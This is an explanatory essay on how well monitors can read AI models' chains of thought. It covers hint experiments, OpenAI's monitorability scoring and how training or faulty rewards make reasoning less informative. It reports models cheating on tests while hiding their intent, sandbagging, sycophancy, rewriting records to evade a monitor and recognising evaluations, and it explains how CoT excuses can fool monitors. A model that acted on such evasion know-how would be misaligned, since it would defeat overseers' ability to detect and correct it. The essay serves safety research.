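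OpenAI attributes the decline in Astra's monitorability to greater capability, but *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the drop is too large for capability alone to explain. OpenAI's explanation is the more worrying of the two, because a company can remove loops from its next model but is unlikely to make that model less capable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so the trend is a concern beyond OpenAI's tests.

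Each position depends partly on how soon something could replace the CoT. If roon is right about interpretability, a firm limit would only need to hold for a year or so, and companies would give up little by keeping to it. If Greenblatt is right, they might need to keep to it for much longer, under growing commercial pressure to break it. In either case, the kind of slowdown Pachocki wants could give researchers more time to find a replacement, if enough companies joined in.

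Any of these plans would also need companies to keep their promises and outsiders to be able to tell whether they had. Dean W. Ball, who supports mandatory technical assessments of AI companies, complained that people in the September debate argued about a complicated design with almost no facts. He compared it to arguing over a public company's finances on social media instead of using audited accounts. Pachocki's factor of two may be accurate, but when he gave it, critics of OpenAI had to decide whether to take his word for it.

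## How much a chain of thought reveals about behaviour

People who doubt that a chain of thought (CoT) reveals much usually cite experiments in which a researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question with a hint towards one option, then checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right option was always (A), and found that the models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions while giving other reasons for their choices. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut CoTs short or added mistakes to them, and found that the effect on the final answer varied a great deal between tasks.

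### Hints that models used but did not mention

Those studies tested ordinary language models that researchers had prompted to write out their reasoning. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question with and without a hint. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured option B. In others, the researchers told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

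The researchers counted only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the option it pointed to, because a model that would have answered B anyway need not mention a hint for B. They then checked whether the CoT mentioned the hint. Exame (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer and didn't mention the hint. This is worse than a chain of thought that only omits the hint, because a reader who doesn't know about the hint could find the false argument convincing.

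These figures show how often a CoT mentions a hint, but a developer usually needs to know whether a monitor can tell that the model used it. In METR's clue experiment, the monitor caught nearly all clue use even though the models often failed to acknowledge the clue. Many of the clues took some work to use, and that work showed up in the CoT.

That can't be the whole explanation, since METR's monitor did about as well when the clues were very simple. The problems probably mattered too. METR's models could not solve them unaided, so a correct answer without a proper solution looked suspicious. On a multiple-choice question, a model can often argue plausibly for the hinted option, and a monitor may notice nothing odd.

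Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava raised another objection at ACL, a language-processing conference, in July 2026. They showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. According to Exame, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test for mentioning the hint counted as faithful on other measures.

Suppose a prompt includes a hint that a professor favours option B. The hint leads the model to give extra weight to the evidence for B, write an argument on that basis, and pick B because of the argument. The chain of thought is faithful in one sense, because it did produce the answer, but it doesn't show why the model leaned towards B. It contains enough for someone who only wants to check the argument, but a developer can't use it to find out whether the model defers to professors.

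Bürger and colleagues saw much the same thing in their diagnosis experiment, where the patient's sex influenced the reasoning but wasn't given as a reason. They counted this as a failure of monitoring, though the CoT might have counted as faithful under Zaman and Srivastava's measures. Both judgements could be right, because faithfulness in their sense concerns where the answer came from, while monitoring concerns what a reader can find out. A 25% mention rate therefore doesn't mean that 75% of the CoTs were fabricated, or that a monitor would miss 75% of serious misbehaviour.

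### OpenAI's three types of test

In December 2025, OpenAI tried to measure more directly what a monitor can find out. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the work, and the paper *Monitoring Monitorability* gives the full account. The researchers built 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments and sorted the evaluations into three types.

Intervention evaluations grew out of the hint experiments. Researchers change one thing in the model's surroundings, see whether its behaviour changes, and test whether a monitor can find the reason in the CoT. Process evaluations use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. Human experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. Outcome-property evaluations use a property of the result that researchers can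 measure reliably, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

A developer might want more than one type of evaluation, because a monitor could be good at detecting a failure and bad at finding its cause, or the reverse. For the invented coding agent that special-cased its tests, an outcome-property evaluation would test whether the monitor notices the special cases. An intervention evaluation could give the agent contradictory documentation in half of the runs and consistent documentation in the rest, then test whether the monitor can tell when the contradiction led to the special cases.

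The suite covers ordinary problem-solving, bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and misbehaviour such as lying and cheating. OpenAI found its models very monitorable in general. The clearest exception was very low monitorability on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy. This fits the hint results fairly well, because a model can favour the answer a user wants without taking any extra steps, so it may have little to write about.

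### Scoring a monitor

A monitor could catch every bad run by flagging everything, so a useful score also has to penalise false alarms. OpenAI's score, G-mean², does this by multiplying two rates:

G-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of clean runs that it does not flag. The name refers to the geometric mean of the two rates, the square root of their product.

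Suppose that a developer has 100 runs in which a model cheated and 100 in which it did not. A monitor that flags 80 of the bad runs and 10 of the clean ones has a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.90, so it scores 0.72. Here is how it compares with some other invented monitors:

| Monitor | Bad runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | G-mean² | Runs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 85% |
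| Lenient | 50 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50 | 75% |
| Suspicious | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 75% |
| Coin toss | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 50% |
| Flags everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.00 × 0.00 = 0.00 | 50% |

A monitor that flags runs at random with probability q has an expected score of q × (1 − q), which is at most 0.25, when q is one half. On the same scale, METR's monitor would score about 0.96 (0.993 × 0.962), although METR's tasks were too different from OpenAI's for a direct comparison.

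The score usefully doesn't depend on how common cheating is. If a model cheated in one run out of a thousand, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time and still score zero. But the score also hides a practical difference between the lenient and suspicious monitors, which both score 0.50. At one bad run in a thousand, the suspicious monitor would wrongly flag about 500 clean runs for each bad run it caught, while the lenient one would raise no false alarms but miss half of the cheating. A developer would need both rates to choose between them.

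Intervention evaluations have a further complication, because some of the runs would have reached the hinted answer anyway, and nobody can say which. Bürger and colleagues, who use the same method, get around this with R, the minimum share of answers that a factor helped to produce. Suppose that a model chooses the hinted option in 80 of 100 runs with the hint, and in 20 of 100 runs without it, so that R is 75%. If the CoT credits the hint in 30 of the 80, or 37.5%, the score for catching its influence, which takes the place of the TPR, is

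min(1, 0.375 / 0.75) = 0.5

This scoring method can overstate how much CoTs reveal. The 75% is a minimum, since the hint may also have influenced some of the 20 runs that could have reached the answer without it. Because the calculation only compares totals, the CoTs that describe using the hint might not come from the runs it influenced. A low score is therefore good evidence of a monitoring failure, but a high score is weaker evidence that monitoring works.

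Bürger and colleagues leave the TNR out of their score. They argue that an intervention seldom gives a reliable set of clean runs, because a hint can influence a model even when the model chooses something else. If they are right, the half of OpenAI's score that measures false alarms is less reliable in these tests than in tests of cheating, where researchers can check the program.

OpenAI's main result was that monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI described most leading reasoning models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. It also found no meaningful decline in monitorability over two of its large reinforcement learning runs, but warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

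OpenAI lists two weaknesses of these tests, among others: they have limited realism, and models may recognise them as tests. A study that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggests that the second problem is serious. On one test, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts. In episodes from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. Exame points out that these figures count only the suspicions that models put into words, and don't show that the models hid anything. Still, the difference makes it harder to assume that a model which writes openly during a test will write just as openly in real use.

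Better alignment could also make the tests less useful, since a model that seldom misbehaves produces few bad runs for testing a monitor. Researchers could still use the evaluations of ordinary problem-solving, but OpenAI says it doesn't know how well those predict whether a monitor would catch real failures.

### Longer reasoning and the monitorability tax

Models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, according to OpenAI. Developers can often adjust this, since many reasoning models have a setting for how much they write before answering. To learn how model size affects monitoring, OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pre-training compute varied about a hundredfold, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy it was to monitor models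 that were about equally capable.

Larger models could be expected to be harder to monitor because they do more computing for every token. This lets them do more of their thinking internally and write less down. But a small model might use its chain of thought badly, which would make its reasoning harder to follow. In OpenAI's experiment, a smaller model that thought at length could generally match a larger one that thought briefly, and was easier to monitor.

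A developer who chooses the smaller model has to accept extra computing or a small loss of capability, and OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both. Suppose a large model solves 70% of its tasks, using 10 units of computing per token and 1,000 tokens per task, or 10,000 units per task. A small model uses 1 unit per token but needs 20,000 tokens per task to solve the same 70%, so it uses 20,000 units. The extra 10,000 units per task are the tax in computing.

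The developer could instead have spent all 20,000 units on the large model. It would then have written 2,000 tokens per task and might have solved 73%. By choosing the small model at that budget, the developer gives up three percentage points, which is the tax in capability. In return, the monitor gets 20,000 tokens of reasoning to read and not 2,000. (The numbers are invented, and real models don't trade length for accuracy so neatly.)

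OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as large, and suggests that developers may need to accept such a loss to deploy more capable models safely. This is encouraging for people who want to keep reasoning readable, because developers can get more of it with existing methods. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model was far off the trend, perhaps by chance. The capability tests also resembled the models' training tasks, so the loss might be larger on unfamiliar work.

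The comparison also leaves out waiting time. Models write their tokens in sequence, so a small model with ten or twenty times as much to write may take longer even if it produces each token faster. The delay might not matter for an agent that works overnight, but it could rule out the small model when a customer is waiting for an answer. The monitor also has more text to read, which raises the cost.

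Follow-up questions may get more reasoning from a model with less compute. After a model had answered, OpenAI left the original CoT in place and asked something like "Did you do something sketchy?" The model wrote a new CoT before replying, and the monitor read that too. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had done little thinking the first time. Repeating the question and giving the monitor all the new CoTs helped further. A developer could use the method only on runs that looked doubtful, instead of having the model reason longer on every task.

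The monitor gained less when it saw the model's reply to the question but not the new CoT. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming with the user but reveal more in their reasoning. In a July 2026 study of cheating, AISI similarly found that models did not reliably report having cheated when asked. Follow-up questions therefore seem most useful for obtaining more CoT, and it would be unwise to treat the reply as a confession or a denial. OpenAI calls its results preliminary because it tried only a few ways of asking.

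### Why a necessary CoT can still leave things out

More text helps only if the model puts the relevant information in it. The diagnosis experiment by Bürger and colleagues showed that a model may leave that information out even on a task it can't manage without a CoT. The patient's sex helped to produce at least 19% of the correct answers. If the CoTs had given sex as a reason for 1% of the correct answers, the score from the hint example would be 0.01 / 0.19, or about 0.05.

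The researchers calculated scores only for facts that raised the chance of the target answer by more than 8 percentage points, so facts with very small effects can't explain the result. They found failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

They explain this by distinguishing two senses of "necessary". A model may need its CoT to do the task but not to handle the particular factor the monitor is looking for. Their scale of necessity has four levels, each stricter than the one before.

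| Level | What the model needs | In the diagnosis example | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It may not need a CoT to answer | The case is easy enough to diagnose at once | Hint experiments found many omissions |
| 1 | It needs a CoT to answer | It has to convert laboratory values first, but can then take the patient's age into account in one forward pass | Bürger and colleagues found omissions |
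| 2 | It can't process the monitored factor apart from the CoT | Age subtly biases the written reasoning throughout | Bürger and colleagues found omissions |
| 3.m | It needs at least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to that factor | It has to reason about age at some length | Near-perfect monitoring in an experiment that probably belongs here |

The scale helps reconcile results that otherwise look contradictory. In an earlier experiment by Emmons and others, the CoT was also necessary, but monitoring worked almost perfectly. Bürger and colleagues think that experiment very likely reached the top level, because what the monitor was looking for itself required sustained reasoning. In their own tests, the monitored fact could affect the model's behaviour by shifting many small judgements the model was making for other reasons.

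They hope for reliable monitoring only at this top level, and they don't know how large m has to be. Even a model that needs fifty consecutive forward passes to think about a patient's age doesn't have to write about age, because it could write unrelated words while processing the age internally. The scale measures how much room a factor needs in the text. Whether the model uses that room for a readable account depends partly on training.

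The influence in this result, a patient's sex, is harmless, but some safety problems have the same form. In sandbagging, a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Its wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes, and only the reason for them is alarming. Cheating on a coding task is different, because the program itself contains evidence. In the earlier studies that Bürger and colleagues review, CoT monitors caught cheating in code very reliably but had mixed success with sandbagging, which fits this distinction.

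Nobody has established which level most real misbehaviour reaches. A general tendency to please the user might slightly influence every judgement, as the patient's sex did. Ordinary cheating seems to fall near the bottom. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, often without reasoning about it in the CoT. It concludes that detection will probably require robust monitoring methods. For failures like these, a developer would be wise to rely first on what the agent did and treat anything useful in the CoT as a bonus.

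### Testing the CoT and testing its reader

Li and colleagues argue in a November 2026 paper that a poor monitoring result can also result from flaws in the monitor. They consider four properties: faithfulness, monitorability, whether observers can see the reasoning at all, and whether researchers can trace a behaviour to a compact mechanism inside the network. They think researchers too often test one of these properties and draw conclusions about another.

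Their study of security flaws shows how this can happen. Someone who saw only how badly the jury of OpenAI models graded the code analyses might blame the chains of thought, so the researchers also looked for signs that the chains of thought were related to the model's computation.

First, the model reread its own reasoning, and probes were trained on its internal activations. The probes detected whether the reasoning contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability or tracing the flow of data, with scores from 0.84 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the words did about as well, so the probes may have shown only that the model had just read the text.

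In the second, more informative test, the researchers found the direction in the model's internal numbers that went with identifying a vulnerability, and held the numbers constant along it while the model worked. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. It also removed the step of identifying a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 chains of thought that had contained it. The effects are modest and close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, but they give some reason to think the written step reflected something the model was using.

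The jury still did badly. Across three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and it graded far too many analyses as "partially correct". When the researchers told it to demand quoted evidence from the code, it instead accepted almost nothing. Two people who graded the 14-billion-parameter model's analyses agreed with each other moderately well, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15. People could evidently reach a reasonable judgement from the material, so the failure reflects the jury's limitations more than those of the CoTs.

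Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they gave models factual questions with a hint from a supposed authority. The monitor correctly distinguished answers the hint had changed from those it had not. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test did not show that the CoT had helped. Seven different attempts to find a compact mechanism for the behaviour inside the network failed. The monitor's success leaves open whether such a mechanism exists and whether the CoTs are faithful.

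Without the rule based on the final answer, the monitor's success would have looked like evidence that the chain of thought was useful.

Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which property each claim concerns and which version of the reasoning they examined, and mark every link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. By that standard, Chen and colleagues' experiment supports a claim about how often CoTs mention certain hints, but a further claim that monitors would miss the hints rests on an assumption. OpenAI's results support claims about particular monitors on particular tasks. They don't establish that the CoTs are faithful, but a developer who only wants to catch cheating may not need faithful CoTs.

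### A monitor that did worse with the full CoT

According to AISI, monitors typically read an agent's actions and reasoning together. OpenAI now monitors all its internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). AISI's security simulation therefore tested something close to normal practice. In that simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of violations when it read only the action log and 51% when it also read the full CoT.

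Exame, whose account appears to draw on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), gives the share of violations that the monitor missed but not how often it flagged clean records. The full CoT is unlikely to have made the monitor more accurate overall, though it could have reduced false alarms. The monitor's TPR fell from 0.81 with the action log to 0.49 with the full CoT, so its G-mean² could not have exceeded 0.49 even with no false alarms. The action-log version would have scored lower than that only if it had wrongly flagged more than about 40% of the clean records.

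If the CoT did make the monitor less suspicious, it may have done so by supplying an excuse. Suppose an agent opens a file of passwords it was not supposed to touch. The log alone would look suspicious, but if the agent argues in its CoT that the user's request to finish the deployment implies permission, a monitor may accept this. The jury in the security study made a similar mistake when it accepted a technical argument that sounded right. A monitor from the same family as the agent might be especially likely to accept the agent's reasoning, which could be one source of the shared blind spots AISI warns about.

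AISI could not easily check this with monitors from other companies. Exame reports that OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full CoTs only with OpenAI's models, and that AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A test with an equally capable monitor from another developer would be one of the more useful follow-ups. If that monitor also missed more violations after reading the CoTs, similarity between the monitor and the model it monitors could not be the main cause.

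Other evidence is more favourable to the CoT. OpenAI's 2025 tests found that monitors gained more from extra thinking time when they could read the CoT. Exame mentions tests presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which the CoT revealed problems that monitors had missed in the actions. The AISI figures come from one simulation with no real systems, so they are weak grounds for abandoning CoT monitoring. But they do show that adding the CoT can make monitoring considerably worse, at least when a monitor reads it alongside the actions and gives a single verdict.

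A developer could guard against this by running the monitor twice, once on the action log alone and once on the log with the CoT, and investigating a record if either run raised a flag. If AISI's two percentages come from the same records, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, and fewer if the CoT exposed any that the log did not. It would cost more and raise more false alarms, but a persuasive CoT could no longer cancel a flag raised from the log alone.

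## How training changes what models write in their reasoning

Developers can improve a monitor by changing what it reads, but no monitor can read a motive that the model has learned to leave out. Whether a model writes down its motives depends partly on how it was scored during reinforcement learning (RL) by graders, the programs or other models that score each attempt at a task. Graders can change what a model writes in its chain of thought (CoT) without anyone intending it, and sometimes without access to the CoT.

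### Penalising stated intentions

Penalising a model for writing "Let's hack" in its CoT can teach it to hide its intent. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, while a second model read the CoT and lowered the reward when it found an intention to cheat. The trained model kept cheating but stopped stating its intent. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list several later studies in which pressure from a monitor also made CoTs less informative.

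A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose that a model earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 if the monitor flags its CoT. Honest work passes 30% of the time and cheating always passes. The monitor flags 95% of the CoTs that state a plan to cheat, but only 10% of those that don't. The average rewards are then

- honest work: 0.30
- cheating openly: 1 − 0.95 = 0.05
- cheating quietly: 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

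This example uses invented numbers and assumes that honest work is never flagged. The penalty makes open cheating a bad strategy, but quiet cheating still earns three times as much reward as honest work. Honest work would earn more only if the monitor caught more than 70% of the quiet cheating, the kind it is worst at catching.

In this example, the two parts of the reward conflict, since one rewards cheating and the other penalizes the thoughts that lead to it. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2026 study by Kaufmann and colleagues that found obfuscated chains of thought under this sort of conflict. If hidden tests kept cheating from earning more reward, the model would gain nothing by hiding its intentions, but the developer would also hardly need the penalty.

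Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of what happens when a model gets feedback from a monitor. Anthropic took records of cheating that its training monitor reliably detected and had the model rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every type of cheating often enough to rate it a severe issue. After up to ten rounds, in which the model could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the types fell below that threshold. Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor and considers the second test unrealistically adversarial. But a developer who did train against a monitor would give the model far more than ten rounds of feedback.

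### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Anthropic also disclosed in the report that it had accidentally put some pressure on Mythos Preview's CoT. A technical error gave the reward code access to the CoT in about 8% of RL episodes. These episodes covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score how good a response looks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

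Anthropic doesn't know whether the training error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, earlier models almost never succeeded while writing long chains of thought, but Mythos Preview did about 3.8% of the time. It is hard to attribute this increase to the error, because Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did no worse, which suggests that it wasn't relying on hidden meanings in its wording, at least in mathematics.

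Outside reviewers worried more about Anthropic's procedures than about this model. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt and a colleague count three incidents. Near the end of Opus 4.6's training, an earlier error had exposed the CoT in fewer than 0.01% of samples. Claude Opus 4's CoTs had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

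They think a check of 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of the inputs contained a CoT, the chance that at least one of the 100 did is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

If an error affected one input in 10,000, the same check would catch it only about 1% of the time. A developer could look for rarer errors automatically by changing only the CoT in a recorded attempt and seeing whether the score changes. Redwood Research guesses that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, though it describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation.

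The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its CoTs free of such pressure. In May 2026, Micah Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the company had made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI had built a system to detect automatically when graders could read the CoT, and had run it on past training runs. OpenAI found that this had happened during part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

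OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, and gave two main reasons. Graders that could see the CoT agreed with CoT-blind graders about as often as two versions of the CoT-blind grader with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

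Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern was about rare statements. Suppose that the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and that the grader marked it down only in those. The share of all attempts affected would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%,

or 15 in a million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its CoT stayed the same, and neither of OpenAI's checks would detect it. Redwood argues that frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny share of one may exceed all the RL in most published experiments on the subject. (The review gives the share as 150 in a million, which makes this argument look somewhat stronger than it is.)

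OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately showed graders the CoT. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models did. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the CoT sounded, didn't change much. Redwood found this evidence compelling for those properties but thinks rare admissions of bad motives might be more sensitive to graders seeing the CoT. It put the chance that the accident had suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%.

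A model that had stopped making these admissions might still write out a harmful plan when it needed to work one out, so a monitor could still catch the plan. The developer would mainly lose the early warning it needs to correct a failure while it is still small. Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI to some extent. Redwood says the published evidence would not convince a reader who assumed the company had selected it to reassure people.

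### Spillover from the final output

In November 2025, Jacob Drori and colleagues showed that rewarding only the final output can also make a model's chain of thought less informative, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the output. If training teaches the network to leave something embarrassing out of its answers to users, it may leave it out of its reasoning as well.

There is also a more direct route, through the arithmetic of RL. In a common method, which Yan and Hewitt use, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Attempt i gets the reward Rᵢ, and its advantage is

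Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the group).

Training then makes every token in the attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This includes the tokens in the CoT, because the method cannot isolate the tokens that led to the reward.

Suppose the coding agent from the invented example, which couldn't install a library and put in fixed values, makes four attempts. The grader sees only the final message and gives higher scores to messages that report no problems. In two attempts, the agent writes in its CoT that it should tell the user about the fixed values, and then does so. These attempts score 0. In the other two, neither the CoT nor the message mentions the problem, and they score 1. The average is 0.5, so the honest attempts have an advantage of −0.5 and the others +0.5. Training therefore makes the words "I should tell the user" less likely in the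 CoT, even though the grader never saw them.

A developer could use one network for the reasoning and another for the answer. This would stop habits from spreading through shared weights, but the reasoning network would still learn from the reward for the answer, so the agent in this example would stop writing honest reasoning anyway.

Greenblatt currently guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning in the CoT than OpenAI's do, mainly because of spillover. He thinks Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the spaces for thinking and answering, and sometimes think in the answer, where graders can see it. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview occasionally thinks in its answers, and that training on those answers may have made its CoT more user-friendly and less likely to reveal secrets. Neither company has published a controlled test of Greenblatt's explanation,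 and their models differ in many other ways.

A CoT can also inherit habits from older models. Early in training, developers often use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Anthropic started Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones in the same way. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the transcripts had also gone through filters that could read the CoT. Redwood says OpenAI sometimes trains on older models' outputs too, so a mistake in one run may affect later models even after the company has fixed it.

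### Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

A CoT can also become uninformative because the reward is wrong. Yan and Hewitt trained pairs of models from the same starting point on the same tasks. In each pair, one model's reward matched the instructions, and the other's favoured something else. Nobody penalised either model for what it wrote in its CoT.

The researchers used three tasks, each with a faulty reward. In the first, the prompt set a word limit, but the model was rewarded only for exceeding it. In the second, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally and was rewarded for preferring Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude. In the third, a coding task, it was rewarded for programs that passed some of the tests and failed others. A separate monitor read the instructions and the CoT, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing a different goal.

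The models with faulty rewards broke the instructions in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the others. The monitor flagged only 18% of these violations. On the word-limit task, models could write three times the permitted length while reasoning mainly about how to stay within it. In some coding runs, the CoT shrank to phrases like "Output code". A stronger monitor helped only a little, because the CoT often contained no evidence of the violation.

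Yan and Hewitt suspect that models mostly discuss what is in the prompt, whatever training has taught them to do. The reward was not in the prompt, so they tried adding a description of it. Their method, reward description training, begins with an ordinary training run. A language model then reads high- and low-scoring attempts from that run and writes several guesses about what the reward favours. The researchers keep the guess that most improves an untrained model's score and start a second run, adding this description to the prompt for half of the attempts. They leave the description out in the training step, so that the model learns to mention it unprompted.

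This table averages their results over three models. The scores use a version of G-mean² that corrects for rule-breaking that would have happened anyway.

| Task | Behaviour the faulty reward favoured | Attempts that broke the instructions, ordinary training | Monitorability, ordinary training | Monitorability, with reward description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | Writing too much | 100% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
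| Comparing responses | Preferring Gemini | 98% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Coding | Passing some tests and failing others | 62% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The improvement on coding looks small partly because of how the researchers counted cheating. If a model planned to write a faulty program and the program failed every test, they recorded no cheating, so spotting the plan lowered the monitor's score. When they instead scored the monitor on whether it could tell which reward the model had trained on, its coding score rose from 0.17 to 0.82.

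The method also caused some false alarms. In the comparison task, the correct reward favoured a tie, and the description said to aim for one "regardless of response quality". Monitors flagged correctly trained models for stating this aim. After description training, one model on the word-limit task became much less likely to break the limit but no easier to monitor.

A developer might do better to use the description to fix the reward. Once someone has read that the reward gives high scores to answers over the word limit, the developer has little reason to train another model on it. Description training makes more sense when there are too many training tasks for anyone to read all the descriptions, or when the developer can't build a better grader.

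These faulty rewards are also more extreme than most real ones. A weak set of tests usually rewards correct programs as well as some incorrect ones, whereas Yan and Hewitt's coding reward gave nothing for a program that passed every test. They also tried a milder version of the word-limit task, in which the prompt no longer mentioned the limit. Monitorability fell for two of the three models and rose for the third, which tended to list the many topics it was going to cover. The problem can therefore occur without a direct contradiction between prompt and reward, though the milder test covers only one task.

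For a developer diagnosing a failure, this is worse than having no explanation. The CoT would show a model trying hard to follow the instructions, so the developer might conclude that the model lacked the ability and train it for longer on the same faulty reward.

### Shorter and stranger text

Developers pay for every token that a model writes, so they often want shorter CoTs. One way to get them is to subtract a small amount from the reward for each token:

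reward = task score − λ × (number of tokens)

If the length penalty λ is 0.0001 per token, a 30-token sentence lowers the reward by 0.003. The model should keep the sentence only if it raises the expected task score by more than that. Writing out the conversion of "1h30m" into seconds may well do so. A sentence such as "Only these twenty tests count, so I'll hard-code the four" may add nothing to the score if the model would write the same code without it. A length penalty therefore tends to remove the text that models write out of habit, including many of the most useful admissions.

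*Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to fall. OpenAI found little decline on average over two large RL runs, but on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the CoTs got shorter and monitorability dropped. Inc. Russia reports that a later OpenAI study, of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, linked lower transparency to training methods and attempts to save computing, as well as to capability and architecture.

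Models also write in increasingly odd language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. The paper also reproduces a mostly incomprehensible passage of GPT-5's reasoning from a METR evaluation, which includes the phrase "Ear illusions".

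Sullivan and Koller prove that RL on results alone places no limit on this drift. They measure drift by how badly a model's probabilities match what people would write:

drift = average over prompts of KL(human text ‖ model text)

KL divergence is zero when the model's writing and human writing have identical distributions, and becomes very large when the model almost never writes things that people often write. If the grader checks only the answer, the CoT can move any distance from human language without affecting the reward. Supervised fine-tuning limits how far it can move, because the model has to keep matching a fixed set of examples. That limit could still be loose if the examples themselves are odd.

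They also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, and suggest that developers therefore can't improve monitorability in this kind of training without harming performance. The theorem is weaker than this makes it sound, because the measure covers answers as well as CoTs. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and that a model writes exactly the same CoTs as people but answers correctly 99.9% of the time. Its drift is

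0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.001) ≈ 0.37.

If the model improves to 99.9999%, its drift rises to about 1.06, even though the CoT hasn't changed. So a limit on drift would restrict the model's accuracy here without making its reasoning easier to read.

Sullivan and Koller recognise that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept writing human reasoning but gave correct answers must have changed what the words mean. But the model could instead write a new, correct argument in plain English, which their measure would also count as drift. They do not show how much reward a developer would lose in practice by keeping the language readable.

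In experiments, the way models wrote their reasoning drifted more in RL than in supervised fine-tuning when a task required behaviour that training could not draw out of the original model. Separate RL runs on the same model and data also developed different ways of writing, so a developer can't assume that a monitor trained on the same tasks could interpret the chain of thought. This is a concern for frontier models because developers train them on new kinds of problems to make them more capable.

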